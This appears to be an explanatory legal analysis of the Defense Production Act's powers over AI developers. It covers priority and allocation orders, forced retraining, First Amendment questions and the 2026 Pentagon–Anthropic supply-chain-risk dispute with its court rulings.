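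One part of the bill mentions AI by name. It would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that currently reports mainly on the use of Title I. The subcommittee would consider a list of fields that includes AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, choose which technologies to cover, and study how they affect work essential to the national defense and how agencies and industry could use them.

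The subcommittee's job is research, and half of its task is to promote the technology's use. The summary lists no power to question developers or set safety standards. But if the subcommittee concluded that the government knew too little about frontier models, BIS could use that finding to justify a new survey.

The bill would also let private experts volunteer for a government reserve, where their work could include reporting to the subcommittee. The reserve could bring in people who understand AI models well, but many of them work for the companies the government might want to question.

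Agencies would have to report annually on their use of Titles I and III, and the committee would build an online dashboard of all actions under the Act. Depending on how officials defined an action, the dashboard might at least have shown that the January 2024 survey was sent and what it was for.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law and appears to have gone no further on its own since the committee sent it to the full House in April. In August, the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

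In June, Davidson also proposed adding the whole text to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The defense bill was a sensible choice because Congress passes one every year, and the 2018 one contained the Act's last long renewal. It is unclear what became of the amendment, but it had not become law by September, when Congress extended the Act through the stopgap instead.

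Marketplace's *Congress returns to Washington after the "blue wave." What's on the docket?* (2026) described the session that began in November as the last before Democrats take over in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then dies, and its supporters must start again in the new Congress. The unanimous committee vote should make that easier, although a new majority might want to add its own limits after the Anthropic dispute.

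Another short extension of the Act looks more likely than a five-year renewal. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers had only a handful of working days left to prevent a shutdown. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. The article doesn't mention the Act.

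The administration has reasons to want a new stopgap to extend the Act. In October it announced plans to use money from the Act to increase gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). As of December 5, the Act was still set to expire on December 11, and a new stopgap would extend it only if Congress included a later date.

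## Can the Act force a developer to supply a model or change its terms?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information about a model. To get the model itself from an unwilling developer, the government would have to use Title I. Its main provision, codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President require any company he finds capable to accept a government order and fill it before others. He can also decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, if he thinks the national defense calls for it.

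Lawyers call the power to put one order ahead of others the priorities authority and the power to distribute resources the allocations authority. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips a week and the Pentagon wants 200. With a priority order, the Pentagon gets its 200 first and the factory can sell the other 800 to anyone. With an allocation, the government could reserve 300 of those 800 for hospitals and the rest for carmakers.

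Until 1991, the President could allocate only materials and facilities. Congress then added services, which matters for AI because most customers never receive a copy of a frontier model. They use it remotely, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs.

Neenan and Nicastro describe firm limits on Title I. The President can't use it for contracts of employment, so he could order a developer to deliver a model but not order its engineers to stay and build it. He can't use it to control wages or prices unless Congress passes a joint resolution. A company doesn't have to help develop chemical or biological weapons unless the President or a cabinet secretary directly authorizes the work. Baker adds that the Act doesn't require a company to sell below fair market value, though it is unclear how officials would determine that value in an emergency.

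### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order with a priority rating and a delivery date. It must also include a statement, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, that the order is for national defense and that the company has to follow the priority rules. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated work, and the higher DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders too. The Pentagon uses DO ratings routinely. Baker explains that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve the Pentagon's DX orders, and few programs get them.

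A company with a rated order can pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company could therefore make that company serve it before other customers.

If a company can't fill all its rated orders on time, it may have to turn some down and offer the earliest delivery dates it can manage. It can also refuse an order for other reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) include these grounds:

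| A company may refuse a rated order if | How an AI developer might use this |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment | The buyer rejects the developer's limits on use |
| It doesn't supply the item or perform the service | The buyer wants a retrained model, or a copy of the model weights |
| It makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The buyer wants a model that the developer uses only internally |
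| The buyer makes the item itself and isn't the US government | A defense contractor with its own similar model places the order |
| Accepting would violate another Commerce Department order under the Act | Commerce has already allocated the computers to someone else |

All these grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department can take any of them away. Bullock and colleagues argue that they don't bind the President either, because they come from an agency's regulations and not from the Act. A developer that relied on them might persuade a Pentagon purchasing officer, but Commerce could then overrule that officer. The developer would have to persuade a judge that the Act itself doesn't allow the order.

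A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order faces the same penalties under the Act as one that willfully ignores a section 705 survey. In either case, the government can also ask a court to make the company comply.

### When the President must find a shortage

The President must make two findings before using Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The requirement reflects Congress's 1953 decision to keep these powers for defense production but generally end their use over civilian markets.

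Under the statute, the President would need the two findings only to ration something across the market, such as AI chips, and not to order one developer to serve the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the findings as a condition on all of Title I.

The outcome would be harder to predict if the government rationed access to a model. The requirement refers only to "material", and the government could argue that answering requests is a service and so falls outside it. A developer could reply that the Act defines materials to include products and some of the services that go with them.

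The President must make a separate set of findings before using Title I to increase domestic energy supplies. Baker notes that the government used this power during California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, and suggests that a future president might use it to route electricity to data centers.

### From copper to face masks

The government used allocations most heavily during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Officials estimated the supply of each metal and gave federal agencies shares, which the agencies divided among manufacturers. A refrigerator maker might get less copper than it wanted, no matter how much it was willing to pay.

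Allocations nearly disappeared after that war. The main exception is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of civilian aircraft that the Pentagon can call on in a crisis. Airlines that take part get preference for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business, so even this program depends partly on the airlines' consent.

Agencies have used priority orders for a much wider range of things, including the B-2 bomber, the President's aircraft and satellite navigation receivers for British forces in Iraq. Neenan and Nicastro cite a government audit that found at least 73 uses of Title I for the COVID-19 pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021.

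Accounts differ on whether any of the pandemic measures were allocations. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the allocation authority to redirect medical supplies. Bullock and colleagues, and Neenan and Nicastro, write that nobody has used it since the end of the Cold War. Bullock and colleagues add that the Biden administration never invoked it. But Neenan and Nicastro rely on an official report covering 2017, and Bullock and colleagues on one covering 2019, so neither source could have included an allocation made in 2020.

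The government's own documents show that it did use allocations. On March 18, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13909, which found that protective equipment and ventilators met the Act's test for scarce materials and let the Secretary of Health and Human Services allocate them. That order only delegated the power, but in April the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a temporary rule that allocated certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves for domestic use and banned exporting them without its approval. FEMA later extended the rule until June 2021, five months into Biden's presidency.

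The Trump administration therefore made an allocation, and the Biden administration kept it, apparently without making a new one. For vaccines, officials mostly used priority orders to direct materials to the right factories, a practice Baker calls "soft" allocation.

The FEMA rule is a limited precedent for AI. It controlled where finished goods could go, after the President found a shortage of them. FEMA didn't use it to make a company redesign a mask or change its terms of sale.

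### Faster access to a model already on sale

The mildest demand the government could make of a developer is for priority service on the developer's usual terms. If an agency wanted to send ten million requests a day to a model that anyone can pay to use, a rated order would require the developer to answer them before its commercial customers' requests. Rozenshtein considers this use of Title I well established, and agencies already place rated orders for software and IT services.

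A developer that had never sold to the government could try arguing that it had no contract to prioritize. Baker points out that the President can require performance "under" contracts or orders, which might imply that a contract already exists. But the government would probably win, because the same sentence of the Act also lets the President require a company to accept an order, and that power would be almost pointless if it covered only orders that companies had already accepted.

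The developer would have a better case if the agency wanted something slightly different from what other customers get. Military and intelligence agencies often need software on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers could argue that it doesn't offer installation on a customer's machines, including the Pentagon's. This argument would be much harder to make if the developer already installed copies for banks or hospitals.

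The government may also gain little from having its orders filled first. A steel mill that sells a ton of steel to the Navy can't sell it to anyone else, whereas a developer can serve many customers with the same model as long as it has enough computer time. Priority would therefore help an agency a great deal when the developer's computers were full, but hardly at all otherwise. It also wouldn't free the agency from limits on use that it had accepted.

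### The same model without the developer's limits

The government might instead demand the same model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The developer wouldn't have to change the model, only the uses it permits. Rozenshtein argues that the outcome of the case would depend on whether those limits are just terms of sale or part of the product.

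If the government used a rated order, it would argue that a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product. It could add that the power to require acceptance would be worthless if a company could attach any terms it liked, because a developer could then escape every order by banning all military use.

The developer would rely on its right to refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". That right wouldn't protect terms the developer had invented to avoid the order, which partly answers the worry about evasion. If Commerce overruled the refusal, the developer could argue in court that the Act lets the President decide whose order comes first, but not change the terms the two sides agree to.

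An allocation might suit the government better, because the President can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company generally has to accept every allocation order, and it can't discriminate against the order by charging more or imposing different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favors the government, but quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

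The government's main problem is that it has no precedent for reading "conditions" this way. In past allocations, officials decided who could have scarce goods and for what purposes. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. A ban on discrimination also doesn't obviously help the government against a developer that imposes the same limits on everyone.

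If the developer had waived its limits for even one customer, such as an intelligence agency or an important commercial client, it could hardly claim that it didn't sell a model without them. It would need to show that it applied the limits consistently before the dispute began.

Liability could become a problem for both sides. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker thinks this covers breach-of-contract claims but not claims by people the product injures. If an unrestricted model contributed to a bystander's death, the family might sue the developer, even though it had tried to prevent that use. Neenan and Nicastro point out that the government doesn't automatically have to reimburse a contractor in such a case, so the developer would want a contract clause requiring reimbursement.

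Even if the government could force a developer to supply a model on new terms, the model might still refuse some tasks. Developers limit use by contract, but they also train models to refuse certain requests, and a new contract doesn't change the model's weights. For example, the model might refuse to choose targets for an officer who is legally permitted to use it for that.

### A retrained model

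The Pentagon might then order the developer to retrain the model. Engineers would typically train the model on many examples of the behavior the Pentagon wanted, adjusting its weights until it stopped refusing. They would also have to check that it hadn't become less reliable in other ways.

The government would start with the statute's wording, which lets the President require anyone he finds "capable" of performing an order to accept it. That test depends on what a company can do, regardless of what it has sold before. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the same view on their websites. Rozenshtein adds that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model arguably fits.

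The government could also cite the ventilators that General Motors made in 2020, since a car company doesn't ordinarily make medical devices. But General Motors had already begun working with a ventilator maker before the government's order, so the order didn't test whether the government can make an unwilling company build something new.

Baker doesn't think the law is clear enough to support such a demand. Baker argues that if Congress wants companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, it should write that into the Act and deal with the risks and liability at the same time. The Commerce regulation, which lets companies refuse orders for items they don't supply, also helps the developer. The major questions doctrine does too, because the government would be claiming a far-reaching power based on ambiguous words. Dodge told the Associated Press that the government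 had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

But many developers sell customization. If a developer regularly adjusts its models for banks or law firms, the government could argue that retraining a model is the same kind of work. The developer would have to explain why removing a safety restriction is a different product from the services it already offers, such as making a model write like a lawyer. That distinction is reasonable, but a judge might struggle to find support for it in a law about production.

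The government could avoid some of these arguments by ordering a copy of the weights and retraining the model itself. A developer that keeps its weights secret would argue that they aren't an item it supplies. It could also point out that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The government would answer that it was buying a copy and the developer would keep the original. That answer is stronger if the developer already licenses the weights to others than if it has never let them out of its control.

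Forced retraining might also go badly for practical reasons. The President can't use Title I to keep individual engineers in their jobs, and some might resign rather than do the work. Those who stayed could do it slowly or carelessly. A judge can tell fairly easily whether a factory has delivered 1,000 masks, but would need expert help to decide whether a developer had made an honest effort to retrain a model.

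### The comparison with Apple

The closest precedent for forced retraining comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple unlock iPhones. The best-known case involved a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. His employer, the county, owned the phone and had agreed to the search. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable the phone's defenses against repeated guesses at the passcode. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that it would make other customers' phones less secure.

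A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the government get into a phone, and Apple objected. The government dropped the case in March 2016 after it found another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge refused the government's request. Rozenshtein quotes the judge's conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

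Both cases involved the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Unlike that law, the Defense Production Act specifically mentions making companies produce things, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer than it had against Apple. The government would also be paying for a product under a purchase order, whereas it asked Apple to help with a criminal investigation.

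The comparison still helps the developer on a narrower point, because a developer would object to removing a safety feature much as Apple objected to making something that would defeat a security feature it had deliberately built. Rozenshtein thinks judges might hesitate to extend even an explicit power that far. Five years before the Pentagon's threat, Baker wrote that it would be better to test the Act's reach before a crisis, and suggested that the Apple litigation "may provide the model and the deterrent".

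### Is training a kind of speech?

Apple also argued that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment, but the government withdrew before the court ruled on the argument. An AI developer could take this argument further, because training a model involves deciding how it should answer moral and political questions, what it should refuse and how it should explain itself. If these are editorial choices, an order to reverse them might force the company to express values it rejects.

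The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which recognized that social media companies can engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. But as Rozenshtein notes, several justices questioned how far that reasoning extends. Justice Barrett, for instance, wondered whether it would still apply if a company left the decisions to an AI system. A developer would have a stronger claim if its employees wrote down the values they wanted the model to have and trained it to follow them.

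The developer could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a website designer create wedding sites with a message she opposed. The government would probably rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), where the Court unanimously upheld a law that made universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds. The justices thought the law regulated the universities' conduct rather than their speech, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the universities' own.

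A Pentagon order could fall on either side of that line. If the retrained model sorted satellite images or guided a drone, its output would look more like a machine's operation than a statement by the developer, and few people outside the military would see it. If the order required the model to defend a government policy when soldiers asked about it, the developer would have a much stronger claim.

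The First Amendment would matter less if the government only wanted to remove limits from a contract. A ban on using a product for surveillance may reflect the seller's values, but it mainly restricts the buyer's conduct. A developer could claim that the government was retaliating against it for its public opinions on military AI, but it would need evidence of that motive.

### An order to stop or slow down

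So far the government has wanted to obtain models. A future administration might instead want a developer to delay one, perhaps because tests showed it could help someone attack the power grid. Title I does not expressly let officials forbid training or release, so they would have to cause the delay indirectly by controlling the resources developers need or how developers spend their time.

Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to build a partial licensing system. In one, BIS would set safety requirements for developers and allocate scarce AI chips only to those that met them. A company that didn't meet them wouldn't have broken any rule about training, but it would have trouble getting chips for its next model. In the other, the government would order companies that didn't meet the requirements to prioritize other work over developing dangerous models.

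The government could support chip rationing by citing the Korean War, when officials decided how much copper a civilian manufacturer could have. It could also cite official guidance that the Title I powers can be used against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. Bullock and colleagues point out that people who worry about advanced AI expect it to create all three kinds of risk.

The developer's best reply would be to challenge the shortage findings. To allocate chips across the civilian market, the President would have to find that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defense needs for them without serious disruption. A finding that some buyers might use the chips to train dangerous models wouldn't be enough. If the Pentagon already had all the chips it wanted, a judge might see the claimed shortage as a pretext for regulating AI. The developer could add that Congress has never passed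 a licensing law for AI.

Rationing new chips also wouldn't stop a developer from using the ones it already had. The government could try to allocate data centers, since Title I covers "facilities", but taking working computers away from a company would be much more drastic than deciding who gets the next shipment of chips. The pending renewal bill would generally limit civilian-market controls to a year.

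Keeping a developer busy with other work could be expensive for the government. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and would use all of them for 60 days to train a new model. If rated orders took up 60,000 of the chips, the same training would take about 150 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the government would owe the company about $2.9 million a day, or more than $1 billion over a year. The developer could use some of that money to rent chips elsewhere and finish on time.

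The orders would also need a real defense purpose. If an agency bought computing time it had no use for, the developer could show that the government was paying for delay rather than a defense need. Bullock and colleagues consider such uses of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. They note that during the pandemic the government used priorities to increase production, never to prevent it.

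### Obeying first and suing afterwards

A developer probably wouldn't ignore a Title I order, because its executives could face prosecution. According to Rozenshtein, Bullock expects the company would comply under protest and immediately ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days.

To get a preliminary injunction, the developer would generally have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Such harm would be difficult to show if the agency only wanted faster service, since the government would be paying for it. A developer ordered to retrain its model could argue that the damage would be permanent, because the government would still know how to use the new version even if the developer later won. The judge would also weigh the government's claim that it urgently needed the model,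 and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the military about what it needs.

Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want without invoking a power, just because it might be available. Rozenshtein thinks the uncertainty about Title I could be useful to the Pentagon. A developer's lawyers might believe an order to drop its limits was illegal, but they couldn't promise a court would agree before the company had lost customers, employees or other government business.

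## What happened when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act in 2026?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without two limits on military use. Anthropic refused. Instead of using the Act, Hegseth had the Pentagon label the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. The courts therefore never had to decide whether the Act could force Anthropic to comply. Two courts have ruled on the label and reached different results.

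### Two limits on a willing supplier

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, so the company hadn't refused to work with the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do.

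In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made that demand a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If that is right, the Pentagon could use Claude only lawfully and still do much of what worried the company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't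 accept the limits.

Pentagon officials objected to a company having any say over lawful military operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack could not reasonably be expected to do that. Lin interpreted the same remark as an offer of flexibility.

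The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir, a defense software company, about the military's use of Claude in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon believed it had. Amodei denied it, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, but press reports that Anthropic submitted in court supported the Pentagon's version. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

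### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

Accounts differ on what an order under the Act would have required. Lin described a threat aimed at the contract terms, but a senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, without any safeguards. That would have been a much larger demand and harder to defend in court.

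The Pentagon had a practical reason to want a deal, since Claude was the only AI model working in its classified systems. Another official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which run the computers Anthropic depends on, are both large Pentagon contractors.

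Trump warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it didn't help during the phase-out. He didn't say which law he had in mind.

### Why there was no order under the Act

The government's reasons for not using the Defense Production Act can only be inferred. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the Act in his post. Three days later, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, wrote only that the administration had "apparently dropped" the threat.

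Officials may have expected to lose in court. The lawyer Joel Dodge told the Associated Press before the deadline that forcing Anthropic to comply seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". An order would also have been more complicated for the Pentagon to issue than one kind of supply chain designation, which Hegseth could make entirely within his own department. The Commerce Department controls Title I orders for AI and might have had to overrule Anthropic's objections.

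The Pentagon was also becoming less dependent on Claude. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work, and OpenAI announced a classified contract within about a day of Hegseth's post. Neither could replace Claude immediately, but the phase-out gave the Pentagon six months to switch. Since Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, the government could expect to keep using Claude in the meantime without a compulsory order.

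An order under the Act would also have been a weaker punishment than exclusion, because it would have kept Anthropic as a paid supplier and implied that the country needed it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, and the tone of the two posts supports this. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". However, the judges in Anthropic's other case disagreed with Lin about the government's motive.

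### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two separate laws. Section 3252, a defense procurement law, lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

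Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **Whose conduct creates the risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
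| **First ruling** | March 26: suspended the government's actions | April 8: left the designation in force |
| **Main ruling** | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The district court's August ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. They had already described a narrower policy in court that would let contractors keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

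The evidence for the designation was thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The memo was dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

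Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case, thought the ruling gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but shouldn't control lawful military uses of a product the military relies on.

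A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. In their view, Anthropic's training of each new version gives it enough influence over how Claude works to create a risk. The Pentagon could refuse future versions, but Katsas wrote that it can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

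The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI safety. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive or subversive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

The decisions don't formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the designation under the broader one remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

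### Both indispensable and a risk

Critics, including Endrias and Rozenshtein, saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. Using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national defense, but excluding Claude would imply that it was dangerous.

A customer can badly need a supplier it doesn't trust. A hospital with only one source of oxygen has more to fear from an unreliable supplier than a hospital with five. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that a company able to restrict uses during a military operation could create a real weakness. If that was Hegseth's concern, both of his threats would have addressed it, one by forcing Anthropic to remove the limits and the other by ending the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic.

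The contradiction is more serious if the Pentagon feared sabotage. Someone who believed that Anthropic might hide flaws in its models would have little reason to order it to supply a model, and even less to make it retrain one. The Pentagon's later conduct also suggested little fear. Hegseth kept Claude in military systems for up to six more months. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Endrias and Rozenshtein, US forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

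The argument therefore works well against the section 3252 designation, which required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin cited the threat to use the Act as evidence that the government didn't believe its claim of such a risk. The argument is much weaker against the designation under the 2018 law as the D.C. Circuit majority reads it, because under that reading a well-meaning supplier can also be a risk.

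### The government's interest in Mythos

Within weeks, the administration was interested in Anthropic again. On April 7, the company announced it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Mythos's ability to automate cyberattacks alarmed officials, but the model could also help defenders find weaknesses first. Anthropic briefed senior officials before any outside release, later gave government partners access, and put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security agencies.

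Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Amodei that month. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos. By late April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. One source said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". But at about the same time, Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

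Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, attributed the thaw to policymaking through contracts. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, she said that the agency negotiating a contract can end up setting policy for the whole administration, and that other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by its failed negotiation.

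Anthropic voluntarily gave the government access to Mythos less than two months after Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. This suggests that the government didn't need the Act to get access to the company's best model. But the Pentagon didn't get everything it had asked for. In late April, it was still using Claude under the older, more restrictive terms and wasn't receiving the latest updates, a source told Axios.

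### What other developers accepted

OpenAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified systems for "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected. Both companies say their agreements respect the same two limits.

OpenAI also announced a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, and said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein were doubtful, because the published terms seemed to tie the limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. The government can change its own policies, so such a limit might disappear without OpenAI's consent. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

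If Endrias and Rozenshtein are right, the companies disagreed less about which uses were acceptable than about who should decide. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay the same even if the law or Pentagon policy changed. OpenAI and Google appear to have been more willing to accept the government's judgment about what is lawful. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

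### Whether a threat is enough

A power the government never uses can still change companies' behavior if they give in to avoid it. Dodge suspected that the administration was counting on this, and told the Associated Press that many pressures might lead Anthropic to "just give in". Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions before Hegseth mentioned the Act, but two days after the ultimatum it publicly refused to drop the rest.

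The other developers' deals are weak evidence that the threat worked on them. xAI signed before the ultimatum. By then the Pentagon was already speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google, and Hegseth's January memo already required the same terms in every contract. OpenAI and Google also had a commercial reason to sign, because they could win work that Anthropic was about to lose. Fear of the Act may also have influenced them, but nothing in the public accounts shows that it did.

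The evidence that the designation changed behavior is much stronger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so the estimated loss from exclusion was at least 20 times as large.

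Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The D.C. Circuit's decision probably increased that fear. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

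Exclusion is now a more believable threat than an order under the Act, because the government has carried it out and an appeals court has upheld it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but didn't when Anthropic refused, which may make the next company less afraid of it. He also gave Anthropic useful evidence for its lawsuit.

Exclusion works only on companies that want business with the government or its contractors, so it is a harsher form of contract-based leverage. A developer that sold nothing to either could ignore exclusion but would still worry about the Act, because the government could issue it an order and its lawyers couldn't be sure of winning a challenge.

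### The reaction in Congress

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected the day after the ultimatum. Warren said Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources, "not to give Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it and weaken the United States against China.

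The consensus has survived so far, judging by the lopsided votes to renew the Act in April and August. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, though, so Congress hasn't faced the situation the senators described.

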